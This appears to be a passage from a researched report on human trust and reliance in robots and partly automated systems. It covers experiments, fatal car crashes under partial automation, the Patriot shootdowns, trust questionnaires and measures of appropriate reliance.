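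Trust fell significantly during the faulty trials, even though people rarely dropped a block and neither the time they took nor how hard they found the work changed significantly. Trust returned to its earlier level once the faults stopped. With only nine participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in performance. But it suggests that people trust a robot less when it makes errors, even if they can easily correct them.

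The wearers did not take over early even when they trusted the robot less. In the faulty trials, every participant still let the motor finish before moving their wrist, and when the faults ended, they went back to leaving the whole grasp to the robot. This was reasonable, because they lost little by waiting. Some also spoke louder or leaned towards the microphone, which suggests they blamed themselves for the faults.

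High standards can be reasonable. Chang and colleagues cite estimates that people grasp objects 4,000 to 7,000 times a day. At that rate, a gripper that works 99 percent of the time would fail 40 to 70 times a day, and some of those failures could spill hot coffee. A wearer who gives up on such a device may have judged its reliability correctly and decided that it isn't good enough.

### Unfamiliarity and fear

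Participants in that experiment gave the gripper an average trust score of 69 percent before putting it on. After the first set of nine blocks, the average was 86 percent, and every participant's score had risen. Chang and colleagues suggest that the first scores were lower because participants were unfamiliar with the gripper.

That is plausible, but participants may have trusted the gripper more simply because it did better than they had expected. During the introduction, a researcher had demonstrated an error and warned them that the prototype might malfunction from time to time. The gripper then worked perfectly in the first trial.

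Fear is harder to separate from ordinary caution. In the bonus version of the maze, 16 of 106 people turned down the robot before seeing what it could do. In the emergency version, 39 of 129 did, and many said they were unwilling to rely on a machine for their survival. The two experiments used different-looking robots and different participants, so the higher stakes may not explain the whole increase. Robinette and colleagues did not measure anxiety, and declining an unknown guide may be reasonable when half of the people without one get out. Still, better performance figures may not persuade people who object to machines making life-and-death decisions.

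### Correct behaviour that looks wrong

People can also lose trust in a robot that has made no mistake. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares an industrial robot arm was reaching for. The robot's display showed simple eyes looking towards the target to a third of them, arrows to another third, and a blank screen to the rest. The first and last blocks of trials contained no errors, but in the middle block the eyes or arrows twice pointed to the wrong square.

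Trust fell after the first block, which had no errors, then rose after the block with errors and again after the last block. The errors are very unlikely to have caused the rise, because only nine of the 28 people shown eyes or arrows noticed the errors, and trust followed the same pattern among people shown a blank screen, who saw no misleading signals.

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch think the arm's movements were responsible. Its joints often took it to the target along a curve, and 11 participants described this as a fault. One thought the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong square. Trust may have recovered as people got used to the curves. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it remains a guess because the experiment did not include a robot that moved in straight lines.

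The same experiment shows that signs of under-reliance can be small. People shown the eyes looked at the correct square about 0.4 seconds sooner than people shown a blank screen, but they did not select it significantly sooner. They seem to have waited for the arm to confirm what the eyes had already indicated. Some of this caution was justified, because participants had trouble telling whether the eyes were looking at the front or back row. But when the signal was clear, they gained no time from it because they waited.

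### Why under-reliance is easy to miss

*The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, says that when people interact poorly with robots, they may never get the benefits the robots could provide. Those missing benefits are much harder to spot than a crash because nobody files an accident report about them.

An incident log can even make under-reliance look like good practice. In the earlier example, a robot succeeds 94 percent of the time and a person 95 percent, each failure costs $1,000, and each job takes $20 worth of the person's effort. Over 200 jobs, the robot would fail about 12 times and the person about ten, so a manager who counted only failures would prefer the person. But the person's effort would add $4,000, for a total of $14,000, compared with $12,000 for the robot.

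Unneeded overrides are hard to identify because they usually end well, and an observer then can't tell whether the robot would have failed. The Mountain View takeover became known because it ended in a collision that Waymo had to report. If the motorcycle had been a little further back, the same decision would probably have looked like careful driving.

This also makes under-trust harder to correct than over-trust. People who rely on a bad robot eventually see it fail, as the imaginary cat owners did, though it may have done harm by then, while people who avoid a good robot don't see it succeed. In both of the 2025 experiments, participants had to keep working with the robot, and their trust recovered as they did. A warehouse worker who switches a robot off after a bad first morning doesn't see it work well, and may keep avoiding it long after an engineer has fixed the fault.

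## Over-reliance outside the laboratory: partly automated cars and the Patriot missile system

When over-reliance on a vehicle leads to a fatal crash, investigators can often use the vehicle's recordings to work out what the driver was doing. Much of the evidence comes from partly automated cars, which steer, accelerate and brake but need a driver to watch the road and take over when the software misses something. Companies testing more advanced self-driving cars have also depended on a person to do this.

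### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second, both to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to lessen the impact.

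The operator was looking down towards her phone, which had streamed a video throughout the trip. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same road. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

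The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing cause. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the in-car cameras. So Uber also over-relied on a person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

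Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to putting the operator first among the causes of the crash. He argues that 72 routine runs of the test route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the driver's mind. He is right that Uber should have expected attention to fade. But streaming a video is a choice as well as a lapse, and the NTSB's findings about Uber already support much of his argument.

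### How drivers stop watching

Over-reliance usually starts with the machine working well. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so operators can become less watchful as a system improves. The cat owners who checked their feeding robot less often after each week without problems behaved similarly. In partly automated cars, some drivers' minds wander, while others deliberately pick up a phone.

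When something goes wrong, the driver may have only a second or two. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision. After glancing inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glancing for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. The participants were driving manually, so someone who also has to work out what the automation is doing could need longer.

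Even a driver who looks up may miss a hazard. In another experiment that the NTSB cites, people who watched brief clips of road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one. In a related study, where half the scenes contained a hazard, people could detect them reliably from less than half a second of video. Drivers seldom meet a stationary car on an open highway, so they are probably more like the first group.

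On February 24, 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds, but neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. He told investigators that he had been looking for directions to a charging station.

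The NTSB attributed his distraction to over-reliance. This is plausible, but harder to establish than the distraction itself, because people also look at navigation screens when driving manually. None of his last three glances at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum that US regulators recommend for the design of such displays. However, his car had warned him twice in the last 30 seconds for looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB also cites several studies in which drivers looked away for longer, or used their devices more, with partial automation switched on. These studies make over-reliance a likely explanation, though they can't show what this driver would have done in an ordinary car.

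A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, is much weaker evidence of over-reliance. The driver hit two stationary cars and killed two people. The NTSB again listed over-reliance among the causes, but it also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was driving at about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone and was probably using her phone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

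### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has examined many more crashes in less detail. It reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) groups the crashes by what happened.

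| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Too little information to classify | 131 | 4 |
| Driver overrode the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no bearing on the crash | 81 | 7 |
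| Tesla was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 211 crashes in the first row are the best candidates for over-reliance. In 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. NHTSA also had usable records of how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

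The accidental overrides involved a different kind of error. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, and may not have realised it. These drivers seem to have been wrong about what the car was doing at that moment, whatever they thought of its abilities. NHTSA thinks inattention was also a key factor in these crashes.

NHTSA's analysis can't show how common inattention is, because drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash weren't in the sample. NHTSA also didn't compare these crashes with crashes of manually driven Teslas, where some drivers must also have been looking at their phones.

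The two agencies explain the inattention differently. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which would be over-trust. It also pointed to the name "Autopilot", which may lead drivers to overestimate the car's abilities. The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system's abilities was not a factor in the two Ford crashes or in its earlier investigations of partial automation. The San Antonio driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. The NTSB's evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about the Philadelphia driver, because the agency never interviewed her and had no information on how well she knew the system.

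Each explanation could be true of some drivers. A driver can also know that a car sometimes misses stationary vehicles and still feel safe looking away on an empty, straight road. Crash records are a poor guide to which of these beliefs drivers held, because they record what the drivers did.

The official counts are no better for comparing manufacturers, because they depend on how each company learns of crashes. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. But Tesla's cars can notify the company of a crash automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Even Tesla's automatic notices are mostly limited to crashes severe enough to set off airbags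 or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, made a fairer comparison. According to the NTSB, it compared Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with similar ones that had only features such as emergency braking, and found that partial automation did not lower crash rates. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. But if partial automation does not make driving safer, a driver who stops watching takes on added risk mainly for convenience.

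### What regular users believe

The IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems. The survey asked whether they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, although none of the systems was designed for that.

| System | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands-free driving | Locks out inattentive drivers | When the driver steers |
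|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 53% | Yes | Yes | Pauses |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% | No | Yes | Steering assistance switches off |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% | No | No | Stays on |

These differences could reflect who owned each system as well as how it was designed. Nissan's system had a modest name and let drivers keep steering, while advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. But most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and most users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were men. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the published version of the survey, warn that the results may not generalise because of such differences between owners.

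The survey also left out owners who had tried partial automation and stopped using it, and people too wary to buy such a car. It shows that over-trust is common among enthusiasts, but it does not measure how many other people trust these systems too little.

### Whether driver monitoring helps

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them and issuing warnings. Older systems mostly checked for force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of attention. Before a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. NHTSA found that Tesla drivers were crashing even while they met the company's monitoring requirements.

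The two Ford crashes show how easily drivers can defeat cameras that check where they are looking. In San Antonio, each glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning, though none lasted more than 0.4 seconds. After the Philadelphia crash, investigators had a driver in a similar car look at a phone he held at the top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

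Stricter rules would have triggered another warning for the San Antonio driver. Euro NCAP, which gives safety ratings to new cars in Europe, wants cars to warn drivers who have looked away for a total of ten seconds out of 30, with the count resetting only after they look at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 seconds out of 30. It is less clear whether another warning would have helped, since he had already had two and gone back to the screen.

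The survey evidence is mixed as well. Most users said attention reminders were helpful and made them feel safer, but feeling safer could encourage a driver to look away. About 40 percent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, though some of them were confusing a temporary pause with a lockout. These drivers may have ignored repeated warnings, and the two systems with lockouts were also the ones that more people treated as self-driving. Lockouts may still be useful, because drivers might have been even less attentive without them.

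Tesla's December 2023 recall was a large practical test of stronger warnings. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy by January 2026. But PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars within a few months, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older cars. Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show that the update failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash. The camera test is more worrying, though it applies only when the camera can't see the driver.

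Another approach is to give the driver something to do. The NTSB cites research in which cars that shared the steering with the driver followed the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* classifies BlueCruise as a system that stays on when the driver steers within the lane. This feature did not help in either Ford crash, because neither driver was steering. For the same reason, the NTSB considers the benefit limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

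US regulators were still investigating these systems in 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, concerns Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that a driver must still supervise. NHTSA wants to know whether the system warns drivers early enough when glare, fog or other conditions reduce visibility. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that nine incidents, one fatal, led to this investigation. If the warnings come too late, even an attentive driver could be in danger, and better driver monitoring would not solve the problem. According to Shepardson, NHTSA also had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB published its findings.

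In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes from NHTSA's records, parts of which are redacted. A driver can have a system switched on without over-relying on it, and outsiders need the redacted details to tell whether the driver was over-relying.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In the car crashes, the machine failed to act and the driver didn't notice. The Patriot missile system made the opposite error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and its operators let it fire. It shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The closest laboratory parallel is the simulated drone war, in which people deferred to a robot's wrong identifications.

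In *Developing AI Trust*, an article for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) argue that the operators could have prevented both shootdowns. The operators had time to examine the tracks and conclude that these were not missiles. They could then have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptors in flight. According to Razin and Alexander, they did neither because their training taught them to trust the system and not to question it when it reported something unusual.

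The Patriot's reputation rested on its record against missiles. In 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but this did not show that it could tell a missile from an aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the crews' trust lacked functional specificity, because the system's success at one function had led them to trust it with another. By these figures, two of the 11 targets it brought down were friendly.

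Testing had given the Army little basis for trusting the system around friendly aircraft. Before the war, testers had carried out a few interceptions of aircraft, tracked tens of passes by live aircraft and simulated hundreds of flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that no test had included. Suppose the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Five hundred simulated flights would have about a 95 percent chance of showing no such mistake, but 20,000 sorties would produce two on average.

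The operators' reliance is easier to understand because rejecting a true alarm could have let a missile through. In the 1991 Gulf War, 28 American soldiers had died in a barracks in Saudi Arabia when a Patriot failed to engage an incoming missile. This danger was a good reason to take every alarm seriously, but not to skip a check that the operators had time to make.

Over-reliance was one of several causes. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the Army had chosen to use its autonomous mode against missiles despite known problems with that mode in air defence. Razin and Alexander say that many factors contributed to each shootdown, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. If they are right about the training, the crews were also doing roughly what the Army had taught them, regardless of what the crews thought of the system.

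## How trust and reliance are measured

In experiments, researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. They measure reliance by recording whether people follow a robot, override it, check its work or step in. After a crash, investigators can often reconstruct what the driver did, but they usually have to guess what the driver believed about the car.

### Questionnaires

A typical questionnaire lists statements about a robot and asks people how far they agree. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses four: the robot system is reliable, it is trustworthy and follows appropriate norms, I can trust it, and I have confidence in it. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the trust score is the average of the four ratings.

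Even a scale this short has problems. A person who thinks the robot follows the rules but isn't trustworthy has no good answer to the second statement. All four statements are also favourable, so people who tend to agree with any statement will seem to trust the robot. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, explain that many scales mix in negative statements to counter this. But answers to negative statements tend to cluster together, which can make distrust look like a separate attitude when the clustering comes from the wording.

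*RobotEQ 3.0* adapted its statements from a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, which does include negative items such as "The system is deceptive". The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) describes a 40-item scale on which people instead estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be reliable, dependable, friendly, incompetent and so on. Their answer about reliability is close to an estimate of *p*, the probability that the robot will succeed. But a robot could also raise its score by being friendlier, without getting better at its job.

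Two trust scales can therefore measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) used both the percentage scale and a scale for industrial robots that includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A worker could be sure that a robot arm is reliable and still feel uneasy when it swings past.

Some researchers score different kinds of trust separately. In *What's on your mind?* (2026), Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 40 people talk to a social robot about personal concerns in three rounds. They distinguished cognitive trust, a belief that the robot is competent and reliable, from affective trust, a belief that it cares about the person. Cognitive trust formed early, while affective trust grew gradually, and a single average would have hidden this difference. It is unclear what calibrating affective trust would involve, since a robot's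 success rate doesn't show whether it cares.

### Many definitions and many scales

Razin and Alexander count more than 100 definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. The second figure comes from Razin and Feigh, who found 62 different questionnaires in a review of 173 experiments published up to June 2021. They left out studies that measured only behaviour, so a count of every kind of measure would be higher.

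In a third of those experiments, the researchers wrote some or all of the questions themselves. This makes results hard to compare, because a one-point fall may not mean the same thing on different laboratories' scales.

Many of the questionnaires are also poorly tested. For 24 percent of the 62, Razin and Feigh found no analysis of reliability or validity. For another 24 percent, they found only Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently people answer the different questions. High consistency doesn't show that a scale measures trust, because four questions about how much people like a robot would also get consistent answers. Razin and Feigh warn that an alpha above about 0.95 can mean that the questions largely repeat each other, and the industrial scale with the uneasiness item scored 0.95.

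Popular scales aren't necessarily better founded. The scale by Jian and colleagues appeared in about 22 percent of the experiments, more than any other. But expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database point out that the scale's creators did not report how they turned a list of words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested those statements. The database's entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), on a newer 16-item scale, records a test of reliability but none of validity.

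Some studies of trust in robots don't define trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 papers and found that ten gave no definition, ten used their own, and only six used Lee and See's. The sample is small and includes six literature reviews, so these proportions are rough. When a paper gives no definition, readers can't tell whether a high trust score refers to a belief, a feeling or a willingness to act.

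Razin and Feigh think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They grouped the different terms in the best-tested questionnaires into ten common factors, and they see a consensus emerging. This is encouraging for researchers choosing a scale now, but it doesn't help anyone interpret the many older studies that used untested questions.

### Measuring behaviour

Most researchers who study trust don't measure behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in robots and other artificial agents, found 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that also looked at what people did.

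The behavior that counts as reliance depends on the robot. The Georgia Tech researchers recorded whether people followed their robot to an exit. In the cat-feeding experiment, researchers counted how often people went to check. For a partly automated car, the natural measures are how often drivers look away and how soon they take over.

When a machine gives advice as a number, researchers can measure partial reliance. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 223 dermatologists using a software adviser. Each doctor judged 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the software's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

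weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A doctor who starts at 70, sees the software's rating of 83 and moves to 76.5 has gone halfway toward the advice and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is less informative when the doctor and the software nearly agree, because a tiny move of the slider can then count as complete reliance.

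Behaviour is easier to observe than trust, but it does not by itself show why a person relied on a robot. A driver who never takes over from an automated car may trust it, be asleep, or not know that taking over is possible.

### How well trust predicts reliance

Küper and colleagues also gave the dermatologists a five-item trust questionnaire. Trust explained 5.8 percent of the variance in how much the doctors relied on the advice, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

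The link may be weak partly because there was little reliance to predict. On average, the doctors moved only about a tenth of the way towards the advice. There are stronger links in other studies, including *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which is also about a software adviser, and Robinette and colleagues' maze experiments with simulated robots. The maze percentages below are the squares of the published correlations.

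| Study | What people reported | What they did | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot guide, emergency maze | Whether they trusted it | Used it in the second round | 0.745 | 56% |
| Robot guide, bonus maze | Whether they trusted it | Used it in the second round | 0.422 | 18% |
| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | How far they relied on the software | Agreed with its advice | 0.425 | 18% |
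| Küper and colleagues | Trust in the software | Moved towards its advice | about 0.24 | 5.8% |

The studies differ in too many ways to tell which features produce a strong link. Even the figure for the emergency maze leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, and the timing of the trust question may have inflated that figure.

In the experiment with the erratic robot, people trusted it less than a properly working robot but obeyed it about as readily. This is the clearest case of trust and behaviour diverging with a physical robot, but with only 40 people in two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in compliance.

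Salem, Lakatos and colleagues analysed the participants' explanations in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. The explanations suggest that many participants weren't acting on a judgement about the robot. Twenty-six of the 40 described something like an autopilot mode, in which they simply followed instructions. A designer who had looked only at the questionnaires might have concluded that people were suitably wary of the faulty robot.

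Trust scores also don't measure whether reliance is appropriate. In the dermatology study, doctors who trusted the software more were more likely to accept its correct advice when they had been wrong, but also more likely to give up a correct diagnosis when the software was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 studies of software advisers, concludes that researchers need to measure appropriate reliance directly, but finds that they still define it in three different ways.

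### Separating good reliance from bad

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios for measuring reliance on software advisers. Both require people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards.

- The **correction rate** is the share of people's initial errors that they correct after receiving correct advice.
- The **retention rate** is the share of correct initial answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice.

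Schemmer and colleagues call the correction rate relative AI reliance and the retention rate relative self-reliance. A low correction rate indicates under-reliance, and a low retention rate indicates over-reliance. Both rates would be 1 for someone who always accepted good advice and always rejected bad advice.

The first answer matters because people often agree with a machine by coincidence. If someone has already decided that an image shows an enemy and the robot then gives the same answer, their final answer doesn't show whether they relied on the robot. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the advice matches the first answer.

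Holbrook and colleagues did not report these ratios for their simulated drone war, in which a robot gave random advice, but the ratios can be estimated from their published figures. In the first experiment, 72.1 percent of initial answers were correct. When the robot disagreed, people reversed 58.3 percent of their answers, and 53.8 percent of their final answers were correct.

Let *x* be the correction rate and *y* the retention rate. There were only two possible answers, so whenever the robot disagreed, either the person or the robot was right. A final answer was correct if the person kept a correct answer or corrected a wrong one:

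0.721*y* + 0.279*x* = 0.538.

A reversal happened when the person abandoned a correct answer or corrected a wrong one:

0.721(1 − *y*) + 0.279*x* = 0.583.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.721(2*y* − 1) = −0.045, so *y* is about 0.47. Putting this back into either equation gives an *x* of about 0.72. In 100 disagreements, the results would look like this:

| First answer | Number | Kept | Reversed |
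|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.1 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Wrong | 27.9 | 7.9 | 20.0 |
| Total | 100 | 41.7 | 58.3 |

People corrected 20 errors but abandoned about 38 correct answers. They showed some judgement, since they reversed 72 percent of their wrong answers but only 53 percent of their correct ones. Their final accuracy was 54 percent. It would have been about 46 percent if they had reversed both kinds equally often, and would have stayed at 72 percent if they had ignored the robot.

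These ratios are calculated from the paper's figures, but Holbrook and colleagues did not report them. The calculation assumes that people's initial answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall. This should be roughly true because the robot disagreed at random, and small departures would change the ratios little. With an initial accuracy of 70 or 74 percent, the correction rate would be 0.70 or 0.73, and the retention rate would still be 0.47.

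A more serious problem is that the same calculation doesn't work for the second experiment. It implies that people reversed correct answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite, so some of that experiment's figures must have a different basis from the one the equations assume. For the first experiment, the calculation agrees with the paper's finding that people reversed wrong answers more often, but the ratios are still best treated as estimates.

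The dermatologists had the reverse problem. When the software was right, they corrected 139 of their 1,384 initial errors, a correction rate of 0.10. When the software was wrong, they kept 487 of their 569 correct answers, a retention rate of 0.86. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65 percent. The software was right on 19 of the 24 images, so accepting its advice every time would have raised their accuracy to 79 percent.

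The scoring makes the doctors look somewhat worse than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a doctor who was unsure was marked wrong. The software never gave a rating in that range. A doctor could also move a long way towards correct advice and still fall short of the cutoff.

A retention rate of 0.86 isn't necessarily good, because someone who ignores all advice has a retention rate of 1. A doctor who always accepted the software's advice would have had a correction rate of 1 and a retention rate of 0, but would have produced far more correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people can't detect a machine's errors when those errors are random, and the software's errors here fell on randomly chosen images. The ratios therefore need to be read together with overall accuracy. They also don't reflect how serious each error is,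 which matters when a wrong answer could leave a melanoma untreated.

Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows that these ratios can reveal changes that do not appear in a trust score. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from software. Highlighting the words the advice was based on raised the correction rate from 0.30 to 0.39, while the retention rate did not change significantly. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. The rise in the correction rate was barely statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating.

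The ratios are harder to apply to robots that act instead of giving advice. A partly automated car doesn't wait for the driver to say how they would have steered. The nearest equivalents would be the share of the car's failures in which the driver steps in, and the share of its correct actions that the driver leaves alone. To calculate them, researchers would have to know what the car would have done without the driver, which Waymo tried to determine by simulation after the Mountain View crash.

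### Why a high trust score can't show good calibration

A questionnaire can show that one group trusts a robot more than another, or that trust fell after a failure, but showing that the trust is justified requires a separate measurement of what the robot can do. Suppose workers in two warehouses give their robots an average trust score of 6 out of 7, but the robots complete 99 percent of their tasks in one warehouse and 70 percent in the other. The workers in the second warehouse are much more likely to be over-trusting.

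A scale that asks for percentages makes it easier to compare people's trust in a robot with its actual reliability. If workers estimate that a robot will be reliable 90 percent of the time, researchers still have to find out how often it succeeds at the same tasks in the same conditions. In the laboratory, they can set this rate themselves, as Okamura and Yamada did with their drone. Outside it, they need a good record of the robot's performance. Razin and Alexander argue that testers must keep reassessing both trust and trustworthiness, because both change.

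Razin and Alexander compare trust in Tesla with its share of crashes, and suggest that its customers over-trust its cars. In early 2022, people trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop safe autonomous vehicles, yet its cars accounted for 91 percent of crashes related to self-driving. Customers may over-trust the cars, but the share of crashes is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since it depends on how many cars each company has on the road, how far people drive them with the automation on, and how reliably the company learns of crashes.

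### Why it is hard to make risk real

Trust, as Lee and See define it, matters when people could be harmed, but Salem and colleagues explain that an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with a serious safety hazard. They also consider it unacceptable to falsely tell participants that a robot is unsafe and hard to control, because this could cause too much stress.

Volunteers might not feel at risk even from a real hazard, because they tend to assume the researchers will keep them safe. Eight of Salem's 40 participants mentioned the experiment when they explained why they had obeyed the robot. Being in an experiment may have influenced more of them, since nobody asked about it directly. Some also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

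Researchers have tried substitutes for real danger, such as a shrinking bonus, an imaginary cat and artificial smoke. Ning and colleagues had people tell the robot something personal, which carries a real emotional risk. This is a better test of whether people will confide in a robot than of whether they will stand next to its moving arm.

Studying people who don't know they are in an experiment would avoid some of these problems. Salem and colleagues thought ethical approval for this would be impossible to get. The Harvard dormitory study did test people this way, but its robot only asked students to open a door.

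Salem and colleagues would prefer longer studies in people's homes, where the robot's novelty could wear off. They ask what would happen to people's trust if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one mistake with severe consequences. Researchers could observe the two years of correct operation in a long study, but they couldn't deliberately cause the mistake.

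## Signals that tell users when to rely on a robot

Designers can try to correct misplaced reliance by giving users better information about what a robot can do. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed surveyed ways of doing this, which they call algorithmic assurances. These are programmed features, such as a displayed confidence level, that designers add to adjust the user's trust.

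Algorithmic assurance is different from assurance in the safety engineer's sense, which is the evidence and argument that a robot is fit for a stated use. Israelsen and Ahmed call the safety engineer's kind "hard" assurance and their own subject "soft" assurance. A robot can have one without the other. For example, a green light that makes people feel safe near a robot arm is an algorithmic assurance even if nobody has tested the arm.

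Israelsen and Ahmed describe a loop in which a signal about the robot's capability changes what the user believes about it. That belief affects whether the user relies on the robot, and what the robot then does gives the user more evidence. The loop can fail at any step. The signal may be wrong, the user may miss or misread it, or the user may believe it but be too busy to act on it.

They sort algorithmic assurances into seven classes, from those built into how the machine works to those that designers can add at the end. Their running example is an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy away from a pursuer while a human supervisor watches.

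| Class | What the designer provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Goals that match the user's | The vehicle avoids risks that older models took |
| Interpretable models | A decision process that the user can read | The supervisor looks up why the vehicle made an odd turn |
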